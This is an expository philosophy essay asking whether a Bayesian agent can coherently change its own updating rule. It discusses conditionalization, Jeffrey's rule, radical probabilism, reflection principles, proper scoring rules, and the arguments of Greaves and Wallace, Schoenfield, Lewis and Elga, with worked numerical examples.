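# Can a Bayesian agent coherently change its own updating rule?

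## Credences, updating rules and changing the rule

Bayesian epistemology, a branch of the theory of knowledge, treats belief as a matter of degree. It describes a person's opinion about whether it will rain tomorrow by a number from 0 (certainty that it will not) to 1 (certainty that it will), called a credence. The theory places conditions on the credences a person holds at any one time. It also includes an account of learning, usually a single updating rule, which is a function that takes a person's earlier credences and some new input and returns her later credences. The standard updating rule is conditionalization.

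People seem to change how they learn as well as what they believe. A doctor who finds that her confident diagnoses are wrong one time in three may start to give her first impressions less weight. Bayesians disagree about whether a Bayesian agent can do this and stay coherent. Such an agent uses her updating rule to revise her credences, and it is not obvious what she could use to revise the rule.

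### What the axioms leave open

The conditions on credences at a single time are the axioms of probability. No credence is negative, a proposition that is bound to be true has credence 1, and where two propositions exclude each other, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate credences. An agent whose credences satisfy the axioms is coherent. Her credences also fix her conditional credences, by the definition

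$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}$$

for any E to which she gives positive credence. This is her credence in H on the supposition that E. Someone who gives credence 0.5 to wind tomorrow, and 0.3 to wind together with rain, has credence 0.6 in rain given wind.

All of that describes what she thinks today, while she does not yet know whether it will be windy. Conditionalization concerns what she should think later. Write P for her earlier credences and Q for her later ones. If she learns E, and nothing more, the rule requires that

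$$Q(H) = P(H \mid E).$$

Ian Hacking (1967) pointed out in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* that the rule does not follow from the definition alone. The notation makes this easy to miss. The axioms relate only credences that an agent holds at the same time. Suppose the person in the example learns, on the day, that it is windy, and then gives rain a credence of 0.1. Her credences are coherent both on that day and the day before, so faulting her requires a further assumption that connects the two days. Hacking called it the dynamic assumption.

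Stacey (2022), in *The Status of the Bayes Rule in QBism*, makes the same separation. (QBism is an interpretation of quantum mechanics that takes the probabilities in the theory to be an agent's personal credences.) In Stacey's example, an agent, Alice, settles her credences on Sunday about an event E that may happen on Monday and an event F that may happen on Tuesday. On Monday, E happens. Stacey considers it natural, and often justified, for Alice to set her new credence in F equal to her Sunday credence in F given E, but not mandatory. Other events may have accompanied E that were so calamitous that Alice reconsiders her view of the world more broadly.

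In a 1926 essay, Frank Ramsey both stated the rule and raised the possibility that Stacey has in mind. He wrote that after observing a fact, one's degree of belief in anything else should equal one's earlier degree of belief in it given that fact. Rescorla quotes this in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization* as an early version of the norm.

### Rigidity and Jeffrey's rule

When is conditionalization right, then? Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who did most to loosen its hold on Bayesian thinking, gave an exact answer. As Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, shows, an agent's new credences come from her old ones by conditionalization on E just in case two conditions hold. She is now certain of E, so that Q(E) = 1. And her credences conditional on E are the same as before, so that Q(H | E) = P(H | E) for every H. This sameness is rigidity. The proof that the two conditions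 suffice takes two lines:

$$Q(H) = Q(H \mid E), \quad \text{because } Q(E) = 1;$$

$$Q(H \mid E) = P(H \mid E), \quad \text{by rigidity.}$$

For an agent who has just become certain of E, conditionalization adds only rigidity to the axioms. The person whose credence in rain fell to 0.1 violated rigidity, because her credence in rain given wind had been 0.6.

Jeffrey took the word "rigidity" from mechanics. In kinematics, one treats rods and gears as perfectly stiff, so that they pass on motion without distortion. In *Decision*, a chapter on preference and causal judgment, Jeffrey treats stable conditional credences as the rods that transmit a change of opinion about one proposition to others. He warns that real rods bend, so one should assume rigidity only within the bounds of normal use.

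An agent should not always conditionalize on the strongest proposition of which she has become certain. Rescorla gives a counterexample. An agent thinks that a vase is blue (credence 1/4), green (1/4) or some other colour (1/2). Let A be a proposition that she thinks impossible unless the vase is green, and to which she gives credence 1/2 if it is. After seeing the vase in poor light, she is certain that it is blue or green, and she gives 99/100 to green and 1/100 to blue. The strongest proposition of which she has become certain is "blue or green". Conditionalizing on it would put her credence in A at 1/4, but it would also leave blue and green equally likely, even though the look strongly favoured green. A sensible credence in A is close to 1/2. Rescorla's remedy is to add a causal condition to the rule, so that one conditionalizes on E when one's new certainty of E causes all the other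 changes in one's credences. The words "and nothing more" in the usual statement of the rule have to be read as imposing the same condition.

(The rule does not need E to be true, incidentally. Rescorla points out that people become certain of falsehoods, and that scientists who conditionalize on instrument readings need a rule that covers those cases too.)

Often a person's credences change without the person becoming certain of anything relevant. Jeffrey borrows an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You are about to hear a recording of someone reading Shakespeare, and you know that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, which you consider equally likely. After a few words you are about 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Definite features of the sound caused this change, but you could not describe them in a sentence that you now fully believe, or recognize such a sentence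 if someone wrote it out for you. Jeffrey does not consider this irrational, since people recognize faces and handwriting in the same way.

For such cases he proposed a more general rule. Take a partition, which is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, and let experience shift the agent's credences over its members E₁, E₂ and so on. If her credences conditional on each member stay fixed, her new credence in any H is

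$$Q(H) = \sum_i Q(E_i)\,P(H \mid E_i).$$

Jeffrey's rule applies when evidence changes your credence in A but not your credences conditional on A and on not-A. Suppose you are meeting a friend at a concert. Let A be that her train is late and B that she misses the opening. Your credence in A is 0.5, your credence in B given A is 0.6, and your credence in B given not-A is 0.2, so your credence in B is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. A half-audible station announcement then raises your credence in A to 0.8. It gives you no information about whether she will miss the opening if the train is late, or if it is on time, so those conditional credences stay the same and your credence in B becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. If the announcement had made you certain of A, the formula would have given 0.6, the same result as conditionalizing on A.

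Because the agent's credence in B given A is rigid, her credence in A given B has to change, from 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, before the announcement to 0.48/0.52, or about 0.92, afterwards. So she has to judge which propositions her experience affected directly, and she cannot use the formula to make that judgment.

Looking for some partition on which the rule works does not help either. When there are finitely many possibilities, one can always use the partition that lists each of them separately, and then any change of credence fits the formula unless it raises a credence from 0. Jeffrey says that to use this partition "is simply to start over from scratch", because the agent must supply every new credence herself. He holds that each of the two rules is right, as a matter of plain coherence, when its conditions hold, and has no justification when they fail.

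### Dogmatic and radical probabilism

Whether a Bayesian can change her updating rule depends partly on what "Bayesian" means. Clark Glymour had defined a Bayesian as someone who updates by conditionalization, so on his definition an agent who gives up conditionalization is no longer a Bayesian. Jeffrey, who called himself a Bayesian, meant someone who chooses the option with the highest expected utility according to her own probabilities. Demski (2020), in *Radical Probabilism*, an essay written for the online forum LessWrong, also separates Bayesianism from its usual updating rule, and finds its core in the idea that probabilities are subjective. On these wider definitions, an agent can give up conditionalization and still be a Bayesian, so the definition alone doesn't settle whether she can do so coherently.

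Jeffrey opposed what he called dogmatic probabilism, the view that every rational change of credence comes from conditionalizing on something the agent has learned for certain. Demski breaks this view into five assumptions.

1. Dynamic belief: a rational agent has different beliefs at different times.
2. Static rationality: at any one time her credences are coherent.
3. Empiricism: her reasons for changing her credences are always observations, meaning propositions that she learns.
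4. Dogmatism of perception: once she has learned an observation, she gives it credence 1.
5. Rigidity: when she observes a proposition, her credences conditional on it stay the same.

Dogmatism of perception and rigidity are the two conditions in Jeffrey's proof, so a coherent agent that satisfies both responds to every observation by conditionalizing. Empiricism then rules out changes in response to anything else.

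Radical probabilism, Jeffrey's own position, keeps dynamic belief and static rationality but drops the other three as requirements. A radical probabilist may still be certain of many things and conditionalize on them all her life. She gives up only the claim that changing her mind in any other way would be irrational.

Of the three rejected assumptions, dogmatism of perception is the one philosophers have criticized most. It rests on a picture of knowledge that *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) rejects and associates with C. I. Lewis's slogan that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Demski thinks the real disagreement lies elsewhere, and that seems correct. Dropping this assumption but keeping rigidity leads only to Jeffrey's rule, which is still a formula, while dropping rigidity and empiricism as well leaves no formula. Demski calls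 a change that breaks rigidity a fluid update. The typical case is a person who says that if she saw a convincing proof of some surprising theorem, she would not know what to think until she had thought about it. Such an update can result in almost any credences. On Demski's account, the remaining constraint is that the agent must not be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that she would accept one by one and that together guarantee her a loss.

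Bradley, in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, says that Jeffrey also denied something not on Demski's list, namely that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world. A dogmatic probabilist could agree with Jeffrey here, since none of the five assumptions picks out the right initial credences. But the point matters a good deal to how much an agent might want to change, because a conditionalizer's later credences always depend on her initial ones.

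### Credences about one's own future credences

An agent who does not always conditionalize can still have opinions about where her opinions are going, and these are open to criticism. The best-known condition on them is van Fraassen's reflection principle, which he proposed in 1984. Let Q(X) now stand for the credence in X that the agent will have at some later time, which she does not yet know. The principle requires that

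$$P(X \mid Q(X) = y) = y.$$

The agent treats her later self as an expert. Her present credence in X is y, conditional on her future credence in X being y.

A weaker condition follows by averaging over the values that the future credence might take:

$$P(X) = \sum_y P(Q(X) = y)\,P(X \mid Q(X) = y) = \sum_y P(Q(X) = y)\,y.$$

The first step uses the law of total probability, and the second applies the reflection principle. The sum on the right is the agent's present expectation of her future credence. The requirement that her present credence equal this expectation is called the martingale property, because a martingale in mathematics is a sequence whose expected next value is always its current one. In the station example, suppose you expect the announcement to move your credence that the train is late to either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. Your credence that your friend misses the opening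 will then move to either 0.52 or 0.28, and the average is 0.40, which is your current credence. If you thought the upward move twice as likely as the downward one, the average would be 0.44, and your credence before the announcement should have been 0.44.

The martingale property does not imply the reflection principle. Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in rain and expects her credence tomorrow to be 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. She strongly distrusts her future judgment, so her current credence in rain is 0.2 conditional on having credence 0.8 tomorrow, and 0.8 conditional on having credence 0.2. Her expected future credence is 0.5, which satisfies the martingale property, but she violates reflection because her conditional credences do not match the future credences they are conditioned on.

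Van Fraassen (1995) proposes an even weaker requirement. His General Reflection Principle requires only that one's present opinion lie within the range of opinions one thinks one may come to have. Anyone with the martingale property satisfies it, because an average cannot fall outside the range of the values averaged. The principle also covers people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers. Van Fraassen's example is a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, although by his own procedures every possible batch of overnight data would bring the figure below 20% by morning. We can see that something is wrong with his procedures without using a betting argument.

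The martingale property is a theorem for an agent who is sure that she will conditionalize on whichever member of a partition is true, because her expected future credence in H is the sum of P(Eᵢ) P(H | Eᵢ), which equals P(H). It is not a theorem for a radical probabilist, and Demski treats it as a basic requirement on rational change, which is especially important because so little else constrains such an agent's updates.

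But these principles cannot apply to every change that an agent foresees. Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would alter his judgment, and he did not defer to the judgment he would then have. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes van Fraassen's original principle as one about learning, or about favourable epistemic changes in general. That excludes changes caused by a blow to the head. A change of updating rule is harder to classify, because the dispute is over whether the agent should count it as an improvement or as damage.

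### Four things that can change

So far "change" has mostly meant a change of credence, as when the announcement at the station raised the agent's credence from 0.40 to 0.52. The agent applied its updating rule without changing it.

An agent might instead change her prior, the credences she started with. Suppose she started with credence 0.01 in a hypothesis and then learned something 99 times as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. Conditionalization raised her credence to 0.5. She now comes to think that 0.01 was a foolish prior and that 0.1 would have been reasonable. If she conditionalizes on the same evidence starting from 0.1, she arrives at about 0.92, so her credence rises substantially without new evidence or a new rule. Conditionalization does not provide for such a change, though Demski remarks that a radical probabilist can in effect decide to have had a different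 prior.

An agent can change her updating rule without changing any of her current credences. Two agents may have the same credences today and differ only in how they would respond to tomorrow's input. If both then have the glimpse of the vase from Rescorla's example, the one who follows the flawed version of conditionalization moves to 0.25 in A, while the one who follows Jeffrey's rule moves to 0.495. An agent who switched from the first rule to the second overnight would keep all her credences about vases. She might also stop following any rule. According to Kvanvig (1994), in *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology*, van Fraassen holds that anyone who follows a rule for revising beliefs must follow a Bayesian one, but that a person can be rational without following any. Kvanvig argues that both claims fail.

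Lastly, she might change the standard by which she judges rules. Van Fraassen's forecaster could ask to be judged by how often his definite announcements come true. But his audience also wants him to be informative, and a forecaster who says "some chance of rain" every evening will do well by his own standard while telling them little. Other standards in the literature are safety from Dutch books and expected accuracy. Philosophers disagree about whether a subjectivist is entitled to such standards. *Radical Probabilism Revisited*, an essay in memory of Jeffrey, defends him against the charge that one cannot consistently regard probabilities as subjective and some probability judgments as better than others.

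An observer who sees only the agent's credences often cannot tell whether she replaced her prior, temporarily abandoned her updating rule, or conditionalized on further evidence she never mentioned. Any of the three could produce the jump from 0.5 to 0.92. In the third case, the evidence would have to be about eleven times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

Now suppose that a dogmatic probabilist reads Jeffrey, finds him convincing and becomes a radical probabilist. What kind of change has occurred? By the standard she held beforehand, a rational change is a conditionalization on something learned for certain. She did learn things: that Jeffrey gave certain arguments, say, and that she could find no hole in them. Conditionalizing on those could raise her credence in the proposition that radical probabilism is true. But that is a change of credence, and an agent could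 become quite confident that she need not always conditionalize while continuing to do so every time. If her way of updating changed too, something happened that her old rule does not obviously cover. (Demski's own description is that the conversion is itself a non-Bayesian update.)

There are four main answers. The first is that the agent should keep her rule, because by her own credences she can't expect any other rule to do better. The second is that she can rationally change her rule without following a further rule. The third describes the change within a larger Bayesian model, in which she was conditionalizing all along on possibilities that the smaller model left out. The fourth treats the change as self-modification, an act that alters how she forms later beliefs, and uses the theory of choice to judge whether she was right to do it.

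## Why a Bayesian expects her own method to do best

An agent who is thinking of replacing her updating rule must use her own credences to compare it with the alternatives. If she is coherent and wants her credences to be accurate, there is a strong argument that she will always rate her own rule highest. The argument is easiest to follow for a single credence, and the mathematics is nearly the same for whole updating rules.

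### Scoring a credence

A scoring rule measures how far a credence is from the truth, so lower scores are better. The best-known one, the Brier score, counts a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, then squares the difference between that value and the credence. If your credence in rain is x, your score is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it doesn't.

Suppose your credence in rain is 0.7. The penalty you expect from holding that credence is

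$$0.7 \times (0.3)^2 + 0.3 \times (0.7)^2 = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.$$

What if you moved to 0.9? You still have to weight the two outcomes by 0.7 and 0.3, because those are your credences, and the expected penalty comes to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Moving down to 0.5 also gives 0.25. In general, someone whose credence is p expects a credence of x to receive

$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = p(1-p) + (x-p)^2.$$

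The first term doesn't depend on x. The second is zero when x = p and grows as x moves away from p, so she always expects her own credence to do best.

A scoring rule with this feature is strictly proper. Write I(c, w) for the penalty that a set of credences c receives if w is the way the world turns out to be. The rule is strictly proper if, for every coherent P and every c different from P,

$$\sum_w P(w)\,I(P,w) \;<\; \sum_w P(w)\,I(c,w).$$

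Some natural-looking rules fail this test. One example is a rule that penalizes the plain gap between credence and truth, without squaring it. If your credence in rain is 0.7, you would expect a penalty of 0.42 for staying at 0.7 and only 0.30 for moving to 1. An agent who measured accuracy this way would have a reason to abandon her credences for more extreme ones even when she had learned nothing.

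Much therefore depends on the choice of score. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, assumes strict propriety because the accuracy argument for conditionalization needs it. The usual reason for accepting strict propriety is that any coherent credence could be the right one for somebody. If you know that an urn holds seven red balls and three white ones, 0.7 is a sensible credence that the next ball drawn will be red, and a score that pushed you towards 1 would penalize you for following your evidence. This reason is convincing when the evidence fixes a number, as it does here, but weaker when nobody can say which credence the evidence supports.

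Under a strictly proper score, everyone expects her own credence to do best. If your credence in rain is 0.7 and your neighbour's is 0.2, you expect her penalty to exceed yours by (0.7 − 0.2)², or 0.25, and she expects yours to exceed hers by the same amount. Each of you therefore has a reason to keep your own credence, but the result doesn't help a third person choose between them.

### From credences to updating rules

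Hilary Greaves and David Wallace extended this reasoning to updating in *Justifying conditionalisation* (2006). They observed that existing defences of conditionalisation did not directly address whether an agent could expect it to lead to epistemically good outcomes. They proved that, under certain conditions, it is the unique updating rule with the highest expected epistemic utility. The proof is short when stated in terms of penalties.

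Suppose an agent is about to learn which member of a partition E₁, …, Eₙ is true. A plan U tells her which credences to adopt in each case, and U(Eᵢ) stands for the credences she will adopt if she learns Eᵢ. By her present credences, the expected penalty of the plan is

$$\sum_i \sum_{w \in E_i} P(w)\,I(U(E_i),w).$$

For any w in Eᵢ, P(w) equals P(Eᵢ) P(w | Eᵢ), so the same quantity is

$$\sum_i P(E_i)\left[\sum_{w \in E_i} P(w \mid E_i)\,I(U(E_i),w)\right].$$

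The part in square brackets is the penalty that someone with the credences P(· | Eᵢ) would expect U(Eᵢ) to receive. By strict propriety, it is smallest only when U(Eᵢ) is P(· | Eᵢ). The agent can choose her response to each Eᵢ separately, so the best plan is to conditionalize in every case. Any other plan that does equally well differs only in its responses to evidence she assigns probability zero.

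The person in the earlier example had credence 0.5 in wind and 0.6 in rain given wind, but set her credence in rain to 0.1 when the wind came. If she had considered that response the day before, she would have expected a penalty for her credence in rain of 0.24 + (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.49 on a windy day, compared with 0.24 if she conditionalized. Since her credence in wind was 0.5, her overall expected penalty would have been 0.125 higher under that plan than under conditionalizing.

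The argument also works without appealing to accuracy. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013), a post on the logic blog M-Phi, sets out an earlier version by Brown that uses the same algebra, but in which the agent chooses a practical act after the evidence comes in. By her current credences, conditionalizing and then choosing the act with the highest expected utility has at least as much expected utility as any other way of using the evidence to choose, and in some cases it has more than all of them.

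These results concern plans that the agent judges before she has the evidence. Suppose she gets the evidence and ends up at 0.1 instead of the 0.6 she had planned. Her credences are coherent, and by a strictly proper score she now expects 0.1 to do better than 0.6. Under such a score, a coherent agent always expects her current credences to do best, so strict propriety can't close the gap that Hacking found between what she thinks today and what she should think tomorrow.

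One could try to close this gap by moving the judgment to the later time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* treats a version of the result in which the agent has the evidence E, counts only the worlds where E is true, and weights them by her original credences. Conditionalizing still minimizes the expected penalty. But weighting the remaining worlds by her original credences keeps their relative weights the same, so this version already assumes what rigidity requires. A radical probabilist will reply that she no longer accepts those weights.

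*An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* avoids expected accuracy altogether. Its argument rests on dominance, where one option does better than another however the world turns out. A small example shows how this can work. Someone gives equal credence to a windy day with rain, a windy day without rain, and a still day. If she learns that it is windy, she plans to put her credence in rain at 0.8, where conditionalization would give 0.5. Compare her with a rival who starts at 0.44, 0.20 and 0.36 for the same three possibilities and conditionalizes, which takes the rival to about 0.69 if it is windy. Add up the Brier penalties for each person's earlier and later credences in all three possibilities:

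| What happens | Her total penalty | The rival's total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Windy with rain | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Windy without rain | 1.95 | 1.91 |
| Still | 0.67 | 0.64 |

She does worse in every case, and we can see this without relying on her credences. This criticism is more serious than the earlier one because she can't answer it by saying that she has changed her mind about the weights. However, it applies to her prior and her plan together, and she could respond by changing either, so it does not show that an agent should keep her current prior.

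### What exactly does she learn?

Greaves and Wallace's theorem covers agents who will learn which member of a partition is true. Schoenfield argues that many rational agents are not in that position. She separates two conditions: the propositions the agent might learn must form a partition, and the agent must be certain that whatever she learns will be true. Meeting both is equivalent to the agent being certain that she will learn each of these propositions if and only if it is true.

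In Schoenfield's example, someone is about to turn on the radio and thinks she may learn that it is raining in Singapore, but also that it might be raining there without her learning it. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.5, and she has a 50% chance of hearing a report of rain if it is raining and no chance if it is dry. If she hears nothing informative and conditionalizes on what she has learned, which is nothing, her credence stays at 0.5. But her credence in rain conditional on her having learned nothing is 0.25/0.75, or one third, because the absence of a report is evidence of dry weather.

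The expected Brier penalties are 0.1875 for the first policy and about 0.167 for the second. An agent who conditionalizes on the proposition she learns can therefore expect, by her own credences, a different rule to do better. Schoenfield proves that, in general, the rule with the highest expected accuracy tells an agent who learns X to conditionalize on the proposition that she learned X. This rule agrees with ordinary conditionalization when both conditions hold.

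A defender of the original theorem might say that the listener learned that she heard static. Schoenfield replies that this defence works only if people always learn every truth of the relevant sort about their experience. But a listener can hear the newsreader's British accent, or the pause before "Singapore", without noticing it.

One drawback of the improved rule is that it requires anyone who learns something to become certain that she learned it. Philosophers who think one can know something without being in a position to know that one knows it tend to dislike such requirements. Aaron Bronfman suggested comparing only the procedures an agent can competently carry out, which might exclude the improved rule. Schoenfield replies that the resulting rule would be messy, would vary from agent to agent, and would no longer be ordinary conditionalization. She thinks a critic would do better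 to deny that the rational rule is always the one with the highest expected accuracy.

This gives an agent a reason to switch from one formula to another, and she can find that reason using her present credences. But the better formula is still conditionalization, applied to a more detailed proposition. An agent who had always conditionalized on the fact that she had learned something could not improve her formula further in this way.

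### Lewis on methods that recommend themselves

The philosopher David Lewis had already asked a more general question in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He considered a person looking for an inductive method to trust, meaning a systematic way of setting her credences from evidence. She wants the most accurate one, but she can't measure accuracy without already knowing the truth. She has to estimate it, and for that she needs an inductive method. Lewis compared her to someone choosing between consumer magazines when each magazine also ranks the consumer magazines.

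Lewis says that a method recommends whichever methods it estimates to be most accurate, and that it is immodest if it recommends itself. Immodesty is easy to achieve. In an example Lewis borrows from Stephen Barker, a fortune-teller looks into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing is reliable, and sees "Yes". But if the method you trust rates a rival as more accurate, you ought to transfer your trust to the rival. If the rival also recommends something else, you should move again. Lewis concludes that immodesty is necessary for stable trust, but not sufficient.

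He then tried the test on a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had studied, the λ-methods. Suppose there are k kinds of thing, and you have examined a sample of s things, of which sᵢ belong to kind i. Your credence that the next thing will be of kind i is

$$\frac{s_i + \lambda/k}{s + \lambda}.$$

The rule works as if you had added λ imaginary things to the sample, divided equally among the kinds. A larger λ means more caution. With two colours and a sample of seven red balls and three white ones, your credence that the next ball is red is 0.7 if λ = 0, about 0.67 if λ = 2, and 0.6 if λ = 10.

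For accuracy, Lewis used a measure of Carnap's. It takes the errors that a method makes when it estimates the frequency of each kind from samples of t things, squares them and averages them. Let rᵢ be the true frequency of kind i, and let q be the sum of the squares of the rᵢ. Carnap's approximate formula for the average squared error of a λ-method is

$$\frac{t(1-q) + \lambda^2(q - 1/k)}{k(t+\lambda)^2}.$$

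A person who uses one λ-method can therefore estimate the error of any other, since all she needs is her own estimate of q. The value of λ that minimizes the estimated error turns out to be

$$\lambda' = \frac{1-q}{q - 1/k},$$

whatever the size of t. The formula makes intuitive sense. In a world where nearly everything is of one kind, q is close to 1 and a bold method does well. In a world where the kinds are equally common, q is 1/k and no amount of caution is too much.

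Take an urn of ten balls, each red or white, and someone who has seen none of them and uses λ = 2. The quantity q is the chance that two random draws match in colour if the first ball goes back before the second draw. There is a one-in-ten chance of drawing the same ball twice. Otherwise, by her method, the colours match with probability 2/3. So her estimate of q is 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.7, and the recommended value is

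$$\lambda' = \frac{1 - 0.7}{0.7 - 0.5} = 1.5.$$

For samples of a single ball, she estimates an average squared error of about 0.061 for her own method and 0.060 for the recommended one. The difference is tiny, but by Lewis's reasoning she should switch. Once she has, repeating the calculation with λ = 1.5 gives about 1.17, repeating it again gives about 0.95, and the value keeps falling. With N balls and no evidence, the recommended value is always (N − 1)λ/(N + λ), which is smaller than λ unless λ is 0.

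Lewis proved that, given this measure and a complete description of some sample, exactly one λ-method is immodest. If the sample is empty or contains things of only one kind, that method is λ = 0. Someone who used it after seeing one red ball would be certain that the next ball was red. With no evidence, she would be certain that any two balls are the same color. Lewis considered this clearly unreasonable, and he seems right.

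The result also depends heavily on small amounts of evidence. After one red ball from the urn of ten, the only immodest method is λ = 0. If the second ball is white, the immodest value rises to about 6. Someone who had adopted the immodest method after the first ball would have given no credence to the second being white.

Lewis still required immodesty, because he thought that someone who trusts a method while knowing it is modest cannot justify staying with it. He suggested either looking beyond the λ-methods or measuring accuracy differently, and preferred the second.

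Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on immodest inductive models*, argued that Lewis had set up the equations wrongly. With Spielman's correction, every admissible λ-method is immodest, so the test cannot help anyone choose among them. Lewis (1974), in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, described the correction as a proposal to ignore circumstances that the evidence rules out when estimating accuracy. Lewis had considered a similar change in 1971 but had thought it would not help when there was no evidence. The two men's theorems seemed to contradict each other in that case. According to the abstract in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, they seemed to conflict only because the two men were using slightly different measures of accuracy.

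Later work on scoring makes Spielman's result look unsurprising. Each λ-method amounts to a prior and a plan to conditionalize it. If its user scores plans by expected squared error over only the possibilities her evidence leaves open, the proof above for conditionalization applies almost word for word, and she will rank her own plan first. The instability in the urn example also fades as the number of balls grows. With a thousand balls and no evidence, λ = 2 recommends λ = 1.994.

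Lewis's condition is therefore less useful for identifying good methods than he had hoped. With an unsuitable measure of accuracy, it can lead a person from one sensible method to another until she approaches an absurd one. With a strictly proper measure, every coherent agent satisfies it, including those with terrible priors. His point about stable trust still holds, because an agent whose own estimates favoured a rival method would be in trouble, but a coherent agent can avoid that trouble without having a good method.

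### Can a method recommend its rival?

In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) reaches a similar conclusion without using any measure of accuracy. He imagines a consumer magazine that has put itself at the top of its own rankings for twenty-eight years in a row. A reader complains that the editors are making an exception for themselves, but Elga thinks the complaint is mistaken. When the editors recommend a toaster, they present the recommendation as a good one, and they cannot consistently do that while claiming that another magazine's contrary recommendations are better. If they print "buy toaster X" and also tell readers to follow a magazine that prints "buy only toaster Y", nobody can take all of their advice.

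Elga applies this to disagreement. Conciliatory views hold that when a trusted advisor with the same evidence disagrees with you, you should move at least a little towards her opinion. If she disagrees with you about conciliation, following the view means moving away from it, and Elga argues that the view can then give incoherent advice. He recommends a partly conciliatory view, on which you move towards your advisor's opinion on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. He argues that this exemption is not special pleading, because any fundamental method needs one.

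Elga's argument applies only to fundamental rules, meaning those an agent has no further way to assess. Most of the rules that people change are not fundamental. The doctor who learns that her confident diagnoses are wrong one time in three can stop relying on first impressions, because she has other ways of assessing them. In Bayesian terms, she had credences about how reliable her impressions were, and she conditionalized on her record.

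Even there, the ban on recommending rivals excludes less than it might seem to. The magazine is inconsistent because it recommends toaster X and also endorses a magazine that rejects toaster X. It could consistently have declined to rate toasters and sent its readers elsewhere. A method can likewise direct its user to consult someone else on certain questions, provided that it does not also answer those questions itself. One may fairly say that the method's answer is then whatever the other person thinks, so it has not recommended a rival at all. But in that case the ban permits a great deal of deference.

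Consistency doesn't show that a method is good, since even the fortune-teller's crystal ball meets Elga's requirement. He explains why the editors can't rank a competitor first, but he doesn't give readers a reason to subscribe.

In *Apriority as an Evaluative Notion* (2000), Hartry Field doubted that evidence could undermine a basic inductive rule when the person weighing the evidence has to use that rule to weigh it.

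Suppose someone uses Carnap's method with λ = 1000 to predict draws from a practically inexhaustible urn of red and white balls. She draws a hundred balls and ninety are red, so her credence that the next ball is red is now 590/1100, or about 0.54. A friend who uses λ = 2 has a credence of 91/102, or about 0.89. His method has predicted the draws far better than hers, and he thinks this refutes her method. She can agree that his record is much better but attribute the difference to luck. She has already used all hundred draws in arriving at 0.54, and given that credence, she expects his to receive a worse Brier score than hers on the next draw, by about 0.13.

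If she gives in and adopts his method anyway, a defender of Field's position can say that λ = 1000 was never her basic rule. On this view, she must have been using a more complicated rule that behaved like λ = 1000 at first but allowed for a change if the record was bad enough. Ordinary people who revise their habits of inference after a string of failures may well be like that.

This defence would fit anything she did. If every change of rule proves that the old rule was not basic, then nobody can change a basic rule, but only because of how we are using the word "basic". The defence doesn't show that she had a single complicated rule all along. She may have had no settled disposition for the case until it arose, and then made up her mind, which is how a radical probabilist would describe it. The defence also doesn't assure her that she is right about the urn. If she keeps λ = 1000 through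 the next hundred draws, she will probably do badly again.

### "My prior is best"

All of these arguments can encourage the stronger belief that no probability distribution could be better than one's own unless it came from someone who had observed more. Demski described and criticized this belief in 2021. A Bayesian might think she is committed to it because she expects every other prior to score worse.

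Demski accepts the reasoning for rivals whose credences you can write down in full. If you think those credences are better than yours, you should already have adopted them, or something better still. But the reasoning doesn't extend to rivals whose credences you can't write down, because you can believe that another person knows more than you about some subject without knowing what she thinks.

Suppose your credence in rain is 0.5. A friend has studied the weather charts. You don't know what she concluded, but you think her credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and you would adopt either figure if she told you. You therefore expect her to do much better than you, because by your own credences, staying at 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.25, while her credence has an expected penalty of 0.09.

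This doesn't conflict with strict propriety. The definition compares your credences with another fixed set, and you do expect 0.5 to score better than 0.9 or 0.1. "Whatever my friend thinks" picks out different numbers depending on how the world is, so it isn't a fixed set. If you can't ask her, you can't act on the preference. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, holds that when you defer completely to an advisor's judgment you should, roughly, believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. Here the expected value of her credence is 0.5, the same as your own credence.

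If you can ask her, you can conditionalize on her answer without changing your rule, which gives a defender of conditionalization a good reply. Greaves and Wallace's theorem allows for this because her possible answers form a partition.

The theorem assumes, however, that the agent's new credences depend only on the evidence she receives. Schoenfield points out that without some such limit, the best-scoring rule would be to give credence 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood. Nobody can follow that rule, so its high expected score is no reason to adopt it. Demski's objection concerns sources that fall between a fixed rival and this impossible rule. They are better informed than the agent in ways she can't specify in advance, but she can still defer to them. One of Demski's examples is a computation that the agent trusts but has not yet run. Her credences allow her to prefer such a source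 to her own prior.

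## What betting arguments require over time

The arguments from accuracy depend on a choice of score, and an agent who rejects the score can ignore them. Older arguments use money instead. They assume that an agent's credences fix the prices at which she will bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 regards $0.70 as a fair price for the ticket and will buy or sell it at that price.

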